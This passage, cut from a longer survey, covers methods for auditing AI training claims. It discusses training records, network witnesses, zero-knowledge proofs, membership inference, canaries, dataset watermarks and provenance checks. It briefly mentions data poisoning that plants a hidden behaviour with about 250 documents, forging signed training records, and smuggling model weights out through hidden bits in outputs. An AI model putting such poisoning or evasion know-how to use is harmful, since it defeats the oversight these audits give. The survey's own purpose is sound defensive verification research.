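| 300 | 95% |

In the experiments, the altered sequences were spread evenly through the run, so even a small share of the data affected many updates. Detection would be much less likely if the alterations were concentrated in fewer updates. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to give a model a hidden behaviour. The chance of detection would be 92% if those documents were spread across 250 batches, but 22% if they were in 25 batches. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten false records, the program would need to repeat about 26% of all updates.

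The table also assumes that a repeat always exposes a false record. This seems reasonable for undeclared data, which would normally change the weight fingerprint and the optimizer's averages. The formal guarantee is weaker because it has to cover any change to the weights. If a change affected 1% of the weights without altering the fingerprint or the optimizer state, only the comparison of one random weight could expose it. A repeat would catch such a change 1% of the time. Since only 1% of updates are repeated, the chance of catching it in any given update would be 1 in 10,000.

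### Can the developer forge the whole chain?

The experiments assume that the recording program records updates accurately, even though it runs on machines the developer controls. White-box cryptography hides the program's signing keys by obfuscating its code. If the developer obtained those keys, it could sign records for updates that never took place, and the chain would still look valid.

Liu and Sharma state this as an engineering assumption. They call their protection of the surrounding Python code "best-effort" and did not commission a professional security audit. They asked an AI agent running Kimi K3 to produce a valid but false chain, and it failed after eight hours. That is weak evidence about what a large company or a government could do with more time. A safer alternative is to run the recording program in a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, which produces a mathematical proof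 that a program ran as written. The reported speeds are for the obfuscated version, which is faster.

The verifier must also hold the starting weights and optimizer state. The chain records only the steps after that point, so the verifier cannot use it to determine what data shaped the starting weights. If the run started from random weights, the verifier could use the seed rule of Choi and colleagues to check that they were random. For a fine-tuned model, the verifier would need a separate training record for the model it started from.

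### A witness on the network

The basic problem is that all the evidence comes from the developer's machines, however carefully the keys are hidden. Peigné and colleagues propose a network device owned by the auditor, which would supply some evidence from outside those machines.

In a large run, no single machine can hold the whole model, so the machines have to exchange weights and gradients at every update. The device copies and hashes this traffic. If the developer fixes the order of all calculations and the network settings, the inputs to an update determine exactly which bytes cross the network, so the device's hashes must match those from an honest repeat of the update. If the developer makes more updates than it records, the device captures more exchanges than the chain has entries, which the auditor can detect by comparing the two counts.

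A developer could start sooner by running signed hashing software on the programmable network cards already in many clusters, but this requires more trust in the card's manufacturer and its software. Neither option covers traffic between chips inside one server, so when the developer splits a layer's arithmetic across those chips, nothing outside the server records that part of the computation.

The developer also has to commit to the computation. At every update, its machines compute a Merkle root for each of six large arrays of numbers in every layer, including the layer's input and output, and the developer publishes the roots in a chain. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so each update would produce 756 roots covering about 35 GB of numbers.

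### Checking one number without seeing the model

To see how such a check works, suppose a neural network has two layers, each on its own machine. The first machine multiplies the data by its weights, applies a simple function to each result, and sends the output to the second machine. The network device hashes this output in transit.

The auditor later picks one number from the first machine's multiplication. The developer repeats the update and gives a zero-knowledge proof of the following:

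1. The row of input data and the column of weights behind that number belong to the arrays whose roots the developer published.
2. Multiplying and adding them, with the chip's own rounding, gives the chosen number.
3. The number belongs to the published output, and the value computed from it appears in the right place in the message that the network device hashed.

The auditor doesn't see the data, the weights or the design of the network.

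Checking every number this way would take far too much computation. Freivalds' algorithm is a shortcut that works for exact arithmetic. To check that C = AB, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which avoids repeating the full matrix multiplication. But chips round their results, and the two calculations round differently, so this test would reject training that was done honestly. Peigné and colleagues instead sample 4,605 numbers from each array. If at least 1% of the numbers are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. For a model of this size, sampling makes the proof roughly 100,000 times smaller than it would be if every number were checked.

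As in *Training Witnesses*, sampling updates is likely to miss false ones if they are rare. If 1% of updates are false, checking 1,000 of them has only about a 0.004% chance of missing every false one. But if just one update in a run of 100,000 is false, 1,000 checks have only a 1% chance of finding it.

The developer must also be able to reproduce whichever update the auditor picks. Peigné and colleagues suggest keeping the weights from the last 100 updates, which takes 81 TB for a model with 405 billion weights. Keeping them for all 100,000 updates of a run would take 81,000 TB. To let the auditor challenge any update in the run, the developer could save occasional checkpoints and replay training exactly from the nearest earlier one, provided it also kept the optimizer state and everything else that affects the calculations.

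### What exists so far

The table lists the main parts of the design as they stood when Peigné and colleagues published it in June 2026.

| Part | Status | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly repeatable training | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs | 1.6–8.2% more training time |
| Merkle roots at every update | Estimated | 0.5–1.5% more training time |
| Open, formally verified device for hashing network traffic | Not built | Unknown |
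| Matching network bytes to arrays in the model | Unsolved | Unknown |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one whole update at 405 billion weights | Estimated | About 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or $14,000 |
| All extra work during training | Estimated | About 2–10% of the training budget |

The second unsolved engineering problem is that, without an agreed format, an auditor can't tell which bytes crossing the network correspond to which numbers. The software that moves data between GPUs divides it up differently depending on its settings, and some of the data consists of partial sums that never appear as arrays in the model.

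Peigné and colleagues estimate that a sensible mixture of challenges would cost about $326,000 for a $100 million run. Most would check a single operation, at about $12 each, and ten would check a whole update. These estimates assume a proving speed that the team has not yet measured on this kind of calculation. A project page on the funding site Manifund, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, describes similar research that is still at the protocol design stage, with prototypes planned.

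The protocol also covers only dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) trained in one place. It would need to be extended to mixture-of-experts models, runs spread over several data centres and reinforcement learning. Step records have an advantage in reinforcement learning because the developer can hash each batch as it is created, but the hash would not show that the batch came from the model's own attempts. Peigné and colleagues suggest that the developer also commit to the random seeds used to generate the attempts, so that an auditor can check that the committed model produces exactly those attempts.

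### Hashing what enters and leaves the building

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway at the edge of the data centre that hashes everything passing between a cluster and the outside world. The developer keeps the traffic, and the verifier receives only hashes and timestamps. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and require the developer to send the matching traffic to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and compares the results. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

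The two sides do not have to trust the same chip. Passive splitters in the optical cables give each side a copy of the signals, so the developer can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the developer has not changed the hashes. The gateway also overwrites unused parts of the network messages and sends the messages on a fixed schedule, to prevent anyone from hiding information in their contents or timing.

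Cankaya and colleagues focus on clusters that serve models to customers, and want to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster. Incoming traffic would matter more for a claim about training data, because a dataset that arrived over a monitored link would leave hashes that the developer has to explain. But the gateway can't show whether the developer trained on a file after it arrived. It also misses data that was already in the building when monitoring began, or that models inside produced later.

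Nobody has built the gateway yet, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could make a demonstration device in a few months. It would work only if physical inspection rules out every other connection, including radio. They estimate that even then, small variations in model outputs could carry up to 40 million hidden bits per second out of a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. At that rate, someone could smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. Replaying the outputs exactly would largely prevent this.

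*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network devices to collect evidence. Its main plan is to evaluate that evidence in isolated facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they become practical.

### Proving every update

A proof of the complete training computation would remove the gaps that sampling leaves, because a false batch in any update would make the proof fail. Generating these proofs is still far too slow for large runs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which proves that a developer trained a committed network on a committed dataset. For an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, each update took nearly 15 minutes to prove. By late 2026, researchers had proved single updates for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, but only for fine-tuning that changes just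 a small set of added weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that these proofs took 122 to 249 seconds each on one GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. The proofs also use whole-number approximations of the GPU's arithmetic, so they do not prove exactly what it computed.

Other systems avoid most of this computation by proving something about the finished weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of the loss that a committed model achieves on texts chosen by an auditor, and estimates that the proof's main operations would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. This time does not depend on the length of the training run, because the proof does not cover the run. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on the model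 being close to an optimum for a committed dataset. This can show that the model fits the declared data well, but not how it was trained. A large network can have many near-optimal sets of weights, and a developer could reach one after first training on other data.

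## Testing a finished model when there are no checkpoints

Replay and checkpoint tests need material that only the developer can supply. A developer may have deleted its checkpoints or may refuse to share them, and an outsider such as a publisher usually has no right to see them. The finished model is then the only evidence. Some verifiers can't download its weights and can only send it text and read the replies.

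*Membership inference* means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. The simplest method computes the model's loss on the example and guesses "yes" if the loss is below some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces false accusations but misses more of the training data, so researchers report two rates. The *true-positive rate* is the share of training examples ("members") that the test flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of other examples ("non-members") that it flags by mistake. Many papers also give the AUC, which is the probability that the test ranks a random member as more likely to be training data than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For an accusation, the AUC matters less than the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

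### How much a finished model reveals

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and found that membership tests barely beat guessing in most settings. Early apparent successes came from comparing members and non-members from different dates. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier using only the words in each article, with no access to the model, found 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best membership test found on the same benchmark.

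Wang and colleagues built a fairer benchmark from models with a public, shuffled training order. They took Pythia at update 97,000 and used examples it had already trained on as members and examples from later in the order as non-members, so the two groups differ only by chance. Six published methods for telling the groups apart had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and none was significantly better than guessing.

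Those methods mostly cannot tell a memorized text from an easy one. Stronger methods compare the model with *reference models* that did not train on the example. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test this approach, typically with 128 reference models per test. When models trained on a normal amount of data in a single pass, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model, which had about 1 billion weights. Changing the random seed that set the batch order could flip the verdict on many examples. For a model with 140 million weights, 713 of the 1,000 most strongly flagged examples were members, compared with about 500 expected from random picks.

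The clearest recent numbers come from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a small part of the data replaced. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to train on. The institute's own model, trained with the same seed and otherwise the same data, served as the reference, which is a closer match than any real verifier would have.

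For new documents that appeared once, the AUC was 0.767. The trained document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect of training was real and consistent. It was still too small to identify most individual documents:

| How the test uses the reference model | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all documents | 3.8% |
| One threshold, with scores adjusted for noise in each document | 8.8% |
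| A separate threshold for each kind of document | 16.5% |
| Separate thresholds and adjusted scores | 31.4% |

Methods without a reference model found at most 1.6%. Separate thresholds helped mainly with short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The unadjusted test found 52% of these posts, compared with 5.5% of full scientific papers from the arXiv repository. With a separate threshold for each number of copies, the test found 14% of papers that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These figures are rough, because each group had only about 100 pairs and one or two unused papers determined its threshold.

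A test with a true-positive rate of 3.8% is of little use for searching a large collection. If 200 of 100,000 documents were in the training data, the test would flag about 8 of them and 998 documents that were not.

It is much easier to tell whether a developer used a whole collection, because the small effects add up. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint from before the final stage, the only one of these references that an outsider could easily get.

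The comparison documents must also be of the same kind as the documents being tested. Because the altered run included many other papers, even arXiv papers that neither model had trained on became more predictable. This gain was almost twice the extra gain from training on a paper itself. When the test compared 13 unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, it wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

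### Why the false-positive rate is hard to establish

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference tests can't provide convincing evidence against a real commercial model. To show that a model's low loss on a novel is suspicious, an accuser must know how often a model trained without the novel would have an equally low loss. Estimating that rate requires training such models with the developer's other data and exact methods. Outsiders have neither, and training even one large model is very expensive.

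Testing other texts on the one available model doesn't measure how often models trained without a particular text would still have a low loss on it. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which half of all models trained without a certain text have a low loss on it by chance, while every other unused text has a high loss. Tests on the other texts would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, although the true rate for that text is 50%.

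Other texts also tend to differ from the disputed one. Articles from after the developer finished collecting data are certainly non-members, but they mention newer events, as in WikiMIA. An accuser could compare articles from just before and just after that date, but this wouldn't show whether the developer used older articles, and the date may be wrong for some sources. If the developer last copied a newspaper's website a year earlier, none of its articles from just before the date would be in the training data.

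Unpublished drafts have the same author and subject as the published text, but comparing the two can still mislead, because other web pages repeat details from the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the first book's text with "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia discusses the books. The test would then wrongly indicate that the novel was in the training data.

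In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership inference tests on image classifiers often flagged unused images as training data when they resembled a training image. The false-positive rate for these similar images was up to several thousand times higher than for the dataset as a whole. Rezaei and Liu describe a trial in which an auditor presents a list of images that a company supposedly used. The company responds with similar images that it could not have used, and the test flags those as well. They conclude that the tests can identify a memorized group of similar examples, but cannot reliably identify which member was in the training data.

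A verifier who has the declared data could in principle train a reference model without the disputed text. But this could take as much compute as the original run, and if the declaration is false, the reference model may differ from the real one for reasons unrelated to that text. Banaei and colleagues avoided unfair comparisons by using a coin flip to decide which documents went into training. Zhang and colleagues' alternatives, except for verbatim extraction, rely on similar randomness.

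### Planting canaries

A *canary* is a meaningless string that someone plants in a text in order to test for it later. The person planting it draws it at random from a set X of equally likely candidates and leaves the others unused. After training, the verifier computes the model's loss on every candidate and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the planted canary, then:

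Pr[the planted canary ranks in the first k places] ≤ k / |X|

Here |X| is the number of candidates. The formula holds for any model, because at most k candidates can rank in the top k and the planted one was chosen at random. A single canary has a 0.001 probability of ranking first among 1,000 candidates by chance. The verifier doesn't need to train any other models.

A single repeated string may be memorable enough to detect on its own, but a verifier can also combine many weaker results. If the verifier plants 20 canaries, each drawn separately from its own set, the probability that at least 10 rank in the top tenth of their sets by chance is about 7 in a million.

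The canary must be chosen at random, and the choice must not influence other training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a random string in a web page's code, where readers won't see it and quote it elsewhere. The ranking also requires access to the model's loss. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) instead proposes invisible canaries that would produce a distinctive pattern of replies to certain prompts.

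A verifier can also give the developer canaries to insert in its dataset before committing to it. The Merkle root then fixes the canaries as part of the declared data, and a high rank is strong evidence that the model trained on them. But the ranks could be just as high if the developer skipped the documents around the canaries or also trained the model on a large undeclared dataset. To check for either, the verifier would still need segment replay, which checks canaries the same way as any other text.

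A low rank doesn't prove that the developer left out the file. Ordinary cleaning often removes random-looking strings, and a string that appears only once may leave too weak a trace to detect. The verifier should therefore agree with the developer in advance that cleaning won't remove the canaries and on how often each will appear.

Canaries are more informative in data that the developer says it did not use. If a publisher plants canaries on its website and one ranks first among a million candidates, the developer's claim that it excluded the site is almost certainly false. This test can reveal added data without replay, but only from sources that someone marked before the developer copied them.

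### Watermarking a dataset

A data watermark spreads the random signal through ordinary sentences. One method uses a secret seed to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and favours green ones when rewriting the text. A model trained on that text may also favour green tokens. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a passage with 28 green tokens where about 9 would be normal. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

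Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, developed a version that needs only the model's replies. They choose 250 pairs of common words at random as a secret key, and a language model lightly edits the dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. The verifier later collects 20,000 replies from the suspect model and measures which of all the possible pairs appear together unusually often. If N is the number of possible pairs, K the number that pass the threshold, d the number in the key, and x the number of key pairs that pass, the p-value is:

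p = Pr[at least x of the K passing pairs fall among d pairs drawn at random from N]

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 possible pairs pass the threshold. A random key of 250 pairs would contain about 2.5 of them on average. If the real key contains 10, the probability that a random key would contain at least that many is about 1 in 4,000. This calculation is valid for any model and any style of text, because it depends only on the random choice of the key.

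Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion weights on three watermarked sets of test questions. The median p-value was below 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and question set. They detected the watermark at the 5% level in 58 of 60 runs, while two earlier methods that also relied only on the model's replies detected it in 36 and 10. Detection still worked when watermarked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data.

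These models were trained on the same 1,000 watermarked examples three times. Pre-training might include a watermarked collection only once among trillions of tokens, a case Huang and colleagues did not test. A positive result could also come from indirect use, such as training on another model's output that carries the same pattern. Like a canary, a watermark cannot verify the rest of the declaration.

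### Getting the model to recite a text

In *verbatim extraction*, the verifier gives the model the opening of a text and checks whether it produces the exact continuation. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly |P| / |U|, where |P| is the number of prompts tried and |U| the number of plausible continuations. If a continuation is 25 tokens long and each token has four plausible choices, there are about 10¹⁵ plausible continuations, so a million prompts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the right one by accident.

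The estimate assumes that all the continuations are about equally likely, which is untrue of a software licence or a list of numbers. It also doesn't show which document the model learned the words from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can complete a text without training on an exact copy of it. They trained a model, found 50-token sequences whose second half it could complete exactly, deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

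Some of these sequences had near-duplicates in the data, some overlapped with other documents, and some followed predictable patterns. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment on OLMo-2-1B, in which many of the memorized sequences were licences and other boilerplate.

If a model recites a long, distinctive passage, that is strong evidence that it trained on those words in some form, but not that it trained on a particular file. The model may have learned a novel's sentences from reviews or fan pages. The verifier should search the declared data for near-copies before concluding that the declaration is false.

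Extraction also misses most training data. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training examples that their membership test had correctly flagged. They estimate that even the easiest one would take more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% probability.

### Testing for the training order

The test that exposed the mislabelled Pythia model looks for traces of the declared training order in a finished model. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed it for a model's owner who suspects that someone else's product is a modified copy. Because of forgetting, recent examples should on average have slightly higher probabilities. For n examples, with L₁ to Lₙ for their log-probabilities under the suspect model and t₁ to tₙ for their places in the training order, the test computes:

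ρ = the rank correlation between (L₁, …, Lₙ) and (t₁, …, tₙ)

A rank correlation compares only the two orderings. It is 1 if they match exactly and averages 0 if they are unrelated. To find out whether a value is unusually high, the verifier could shuffle the positions many times and recompute ρ for each shuffle. In practice a standard formula gives almost the same answer without any shuffling:

t = ρ × √( (n − 2) / (1 − ρ²) )

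With a correlation of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, t is about 1, and a value at least that large occurs by chance about 16% of the time. With a million examples, t is about 10, and the probability is around 10⁻²³, so the test can use correlations that would be meaningless in a small sample.

The random order gives the test a valid null hypothesis. If the suspect model has no connection with the declared run, every possible order is as likely as the declared one, so the real ρ is one more draw from the shuffled values. Some texts are easier, older or better written, but a random shuffle spreads them evenly through the run, so these differences don't invalidate the test. The verifier therefore doesn't need a model trained without the data, which ordinary membership inference lacks. The test is valid only if the shuffle was random. Under the seed rule, a hash of the dataset determines the order,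 so the verifier can check that the developer didn't choose it.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their predictions of general text. In control tests, models that had trained on other data or in another order, including Llama 3 8B, never gave a p-value below 0.1. For the Pythia models, each test used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, about 0.002% of the number of tokens used in the original training.

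A good reference model makes the test much more sensitive. In one test that used 20 million tokens on a Pythia model, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a Pythia model of the same size that had trained on nearly the same data in a different order. The test also worked when the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from the model's predicted tokens alone. With only text that a model had already produced, the test needed several hundred thousand tokens to give consistently low p-values.

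A significant correlation shows that the model is connected to a run that used much of the tested data in roughly the declared order. The correlation could persist even if the run left out some declared examples or included undeclared ones, so it doesn't establish that the declaration is complete. A fine-tuned copy of someone else's model would also show a correlation with the original model's training order.

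The test is useful alongside segment replay when a company offers a model only through an online service. Replay may show that a training transcript is sound, but the service could be running a different model. If the service's replies show traces of the order in which the replayed run used its training data, the verifier has good evidence that the served model is related to that run, although the company may have trained the model further on undeclared data.

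### When a test finds nothing

A negative result for an individual document provides almost no evidence that the developer didn't use it. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used a certain article, and applies a test with the 3.8% true-positive and 1% false-positive rates that Banaei and colleagues measured. If the test doesn't flag the article, that probability falls only to 49.3%.

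Forgetting is part of the reason. In the same experiment, documents from the first 4,000 updates had kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by the end of the stage. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then left 89% of the average effect intact but changed which documents showed it most clearly.

A negative result can be stronger evidence for a collection of documents than for a single document. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting use and a 5% false-alarm rate, a negative result lowers the probability that the developer used the collection from 50% to about 17%. This assumes the verifier has a close reference model and well-matched documents that the developer certainly didn't use. The result also applies to the collection as a whole, so the developer may still have used a few of its documents. To support a claim that one particular novel was excluded, the verifier would need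 a complete record of the training data and a way to search it for the novel.

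## Checking what the data contain and where they came from

A developer can train on exactly the files it declared and still describe them falsely. For example, a folder labelled "German newspapers" could contain something else. The commitment, the memory tests and the replays would all still pass, because they establish which files went into the run, not what those files contain.

Some wrong labels are honest mistakes, and others are lies. A developer may describe a scraped forum as human writing without realizing that members had pasted in chatbot answers, or may repeat a data vendor's mistake about a licence. A dishonest developer could list texts on a restricted subject under a harmless heading, or present the output of another company's model as the work of its own staff. According to Shen and colleagues, California's AB 2013 requires developers to describe whether and how they used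 *synthetic data* (data that a model generated), so hiding the use of such data would also make a legally required statement false.

### Four checks on the declared data

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, suggests four ways to audit the data themselves. It reports no experiments testing them.

The simplest check is to count tokens. Different kinds of text use tokens at different rates, so chemistry papers in a folder declared to contain Python code would stand out. But token counts probably wouldn't distinguish a newspaper's articles from a good imitation by a language model, or an ordinary chemistry textbook from a dangerous one with much the same vocabulary. They can also raise false alarms about regional dialects and new kinds of data, including the growing amount of synthetic text.

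Tracing tests the declared origin directly. The verifier picks documents at random, and the developer has to show where each one came from. The developer can point to the document's place in a public dataset, name a supplier who confirms having provided it, or, for synthetic data, hand over the program that generated it. The sampling odds are the same as for segment replay. If 1% of documents have a false origin, tracing about 300 is very likely to catch at least one, but a few hundred mislabelled documents among a billion would almost certainly be missed.

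Tracing also depends on the sources being honest. A supplier may confirm a false account, and outsiders can plant material in a public dataset. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only public datasets old enough that nobody could practically have prepared them to support a false account, but models trained on older data may perform worse. If there are many suppliers, a whistleblower programme might expose a false account. Whistleblowers may be the only source of evidence about some claims. Shen and colleagues point out that a model's replies can't show whether people consented to the use of their data or what the developer paid its data workers. They expect that workers, vendors or consumers who know such claims are false may have to push for checks.

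A verifier can also compute another model's loss on the declared data. A low loss means that the data resemble what that model was trained on. If a collection declared as ordinary English web pages has a much higher loss than web pages from a known source, the verifier should look more closely. But a low loss doesn't establish where the data came from. Synthetic text is often easy to predict, so it could pass as ordinary web text, while accurately declared data in a rare language could fail the check.

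The most flexible option is to have a capable AI model read the data and report anything that doesn't fit the description. The model could recognize a restricted subject that token counts would miss, but it might fail if the developer had disguised the material. Baker and colleagues give the example of obscured biological sequences. They suggest keeping secure copies of the data to inspect later with better methods, which may deter a developer that expects its violation to matter for years.

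Using a model as large as the trained one to inspect all the data would add about a third to the run's compute. A smaller model would use less, but false alarms would remain a problem. An inspector that wrongly flagged one document in 1,000 would flag a million documents in a clean collection of a billion, and someone would have to decide what to do with them.

### Why the code needs checking

Segment replay repeats whatever the declared code does. If a developer describes a program as ordinary training but the program sets the weights in some other way, the verifier's copy will do the same, and the checkpoints will match even though the declared data may have had little to do with the result.

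Baker and colleagues propose requiring the code to have the structure of *gradient descent*, the method of repeatedly adjusting weights by their gradients. In a slightly simplified form, every update must fit two equations:

- gᵢ = ∇L(f(Xᵢ; Wᵢ))
- Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the batch, Wᵢ the current weights and f the model's calculation on that batch. L turns the output into a loss, ∇ is the gradient, and u is the update rule, which turns the gradients so far into a change in the weights. The update rule has to be simple, and Baker and colleagues suggest a limit of 10,000 characters of Python, including any calls to standard libraries.

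The developer supplies these parts as separate functions. The verifier runs each one in isolation with only its permitted inputs, so the update rule receives gradients but never the training data. The verifier can also replace the developer's gradient calculation with a trusted one and compare the results. Unexpected behaviour could then remain mainly in the model's calculation and the loss, so the verifier can concentrate on reading that code.

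The structure covers most common optimizers, including those used in reinforcement learning. But the second equation, as written, does not allow for the weight decay in AdamW, which depends on the weights as well as the gradients, so a working rule would need to include that term. Separating the functions may also slow the program down. Baker and colleagues therefore expect that a developer may have to submit two versions of the program, one arranged for inspection and one that runs at the declared speed. The verifier would then check that their outputs agree.

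An AI model could read the remaining code, or the verifier could use *formal verification*, which proves mathematically that a program behaves in a certain way. This may force developers to write code in a restricted style, which would slow their engineers. Baker and colleagues think the task is easier than finding hidden behaviour in software generally, because the verifier only has to know what the code does with the declared data, not with every possible input. They still list tests for deceptive code and data as an open research problem.

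### Inspecting data that the developer keeps secret

All of these checks require access to the data, which a developer may regard as a trade secret and a government may classify. The verifier may have secrets too. If the model used to inspect the data is valuable, its owner won't want to give the developer a copy.

One solution is a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The developer brings in its data and code, the verifier brings in its tests, and only the agreed result leaves the cluster. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as work still to be done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

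*Confidential computing* relies on the chip's security features instead of the building's. These features hide a program's data from the machine's owner and certify which program ran. The two sides could jointly approve an inspection program and run it without either seeing the other's files. Some Nvidia GPUs already have such features, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

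Someone may still have to look at the documents that an automated check flags. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers ways to verify limits on AI research, including reviews of training code. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the work highlights automated reviews that would protect private material and involve a human only when necessary. This approach could also work for training data if the false-alarm rate were low enough.

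The developer's remaining option is to withhold the data and prove claims about them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* does this with quota proofs for declared categories, but the proofs don't check whether the category labels are correct. To test the labels, the developer would have to prove that an agreed inspection model, run on the committed documents, produced a particular result.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites two measurements of how long such proofs take. One system needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparing commitments. Another needed about 2,646 seconds for each token produced by a model with 7 billion weights. At 803 seconds per document, proving the verdicts on a billion documents would take about 25,000 years of computing time, but proving them for a random sample of 300 would take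 less than three days. Proofs could therefore support a claim that no more than about 1% of the data is of some kind, but not a claim that none of it is. They would also confirm only what the inspection model's verdicts were, and those verdicts might be wrong.

### When the model produces its own training data

So far the verifier has had a finished dataset to inspect, but in reinforcement learning the model writes some of the data during training. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and the model writes an attempt, which researchers call a *rollout*. A *grader* then scores the attempt. The grader may be a program that compares the answer with a known solution, or it may be another language model. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the model writes new attempts with the new weights.

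The developer can't commit to these attempts before training, so the protocol of Choi and colleagues doesn't apply. Publishing datasets in instalments doesn't help either, because each update can depend on attempts the model generated only minutes earlier.

This affects a large part of current training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, presents an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training falls from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computation between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026. *Post-training*, everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections, and post-training also includes some work on fixed datasets that a developer could commit to in advance. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that additional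 training and reinforcement learning took 85% of the computation for that coding model, which was built on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

The share can be much smaller. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing time and energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model for the version with 32 billion weights took 1.12 million GPU-hours. The later stages specific to the reasoning version took about 97,000 GPU-hours, or 8% of the combined total, and generating attempts used 87% of the energy in those stages.

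Olmo 3 also depended heavily on synthetic data that its developers made before the relevant training stages. Generating and filtering these data emitted an estimated 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs. Such a model's developer can commit to the synthetic data in advance, but a verifier would still want to know which model generated them.

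The amount of computation also understates how much reinforcement learning contributes to a model's capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published in December 2026. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. A declaration that covered only the pre-training data would leave out much of what made the later models more capable.

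### Committing to prompts, graders and seeds

Before training, the developer can still commit to most of what determines the attempts by publishing roots for the prompts and graders, along with the starting weights and a rule for generating random seeds. As the model writes each attempt, the developer can add a hash of the attempt and its score to a step record.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used part of this approach in a real run. They trained a reasoning model with 32 billion weights on attempts generated by contributors around the world, whom they didn't trust. To keep contributors from choosing easy problems, the system computed a seed for each submission:

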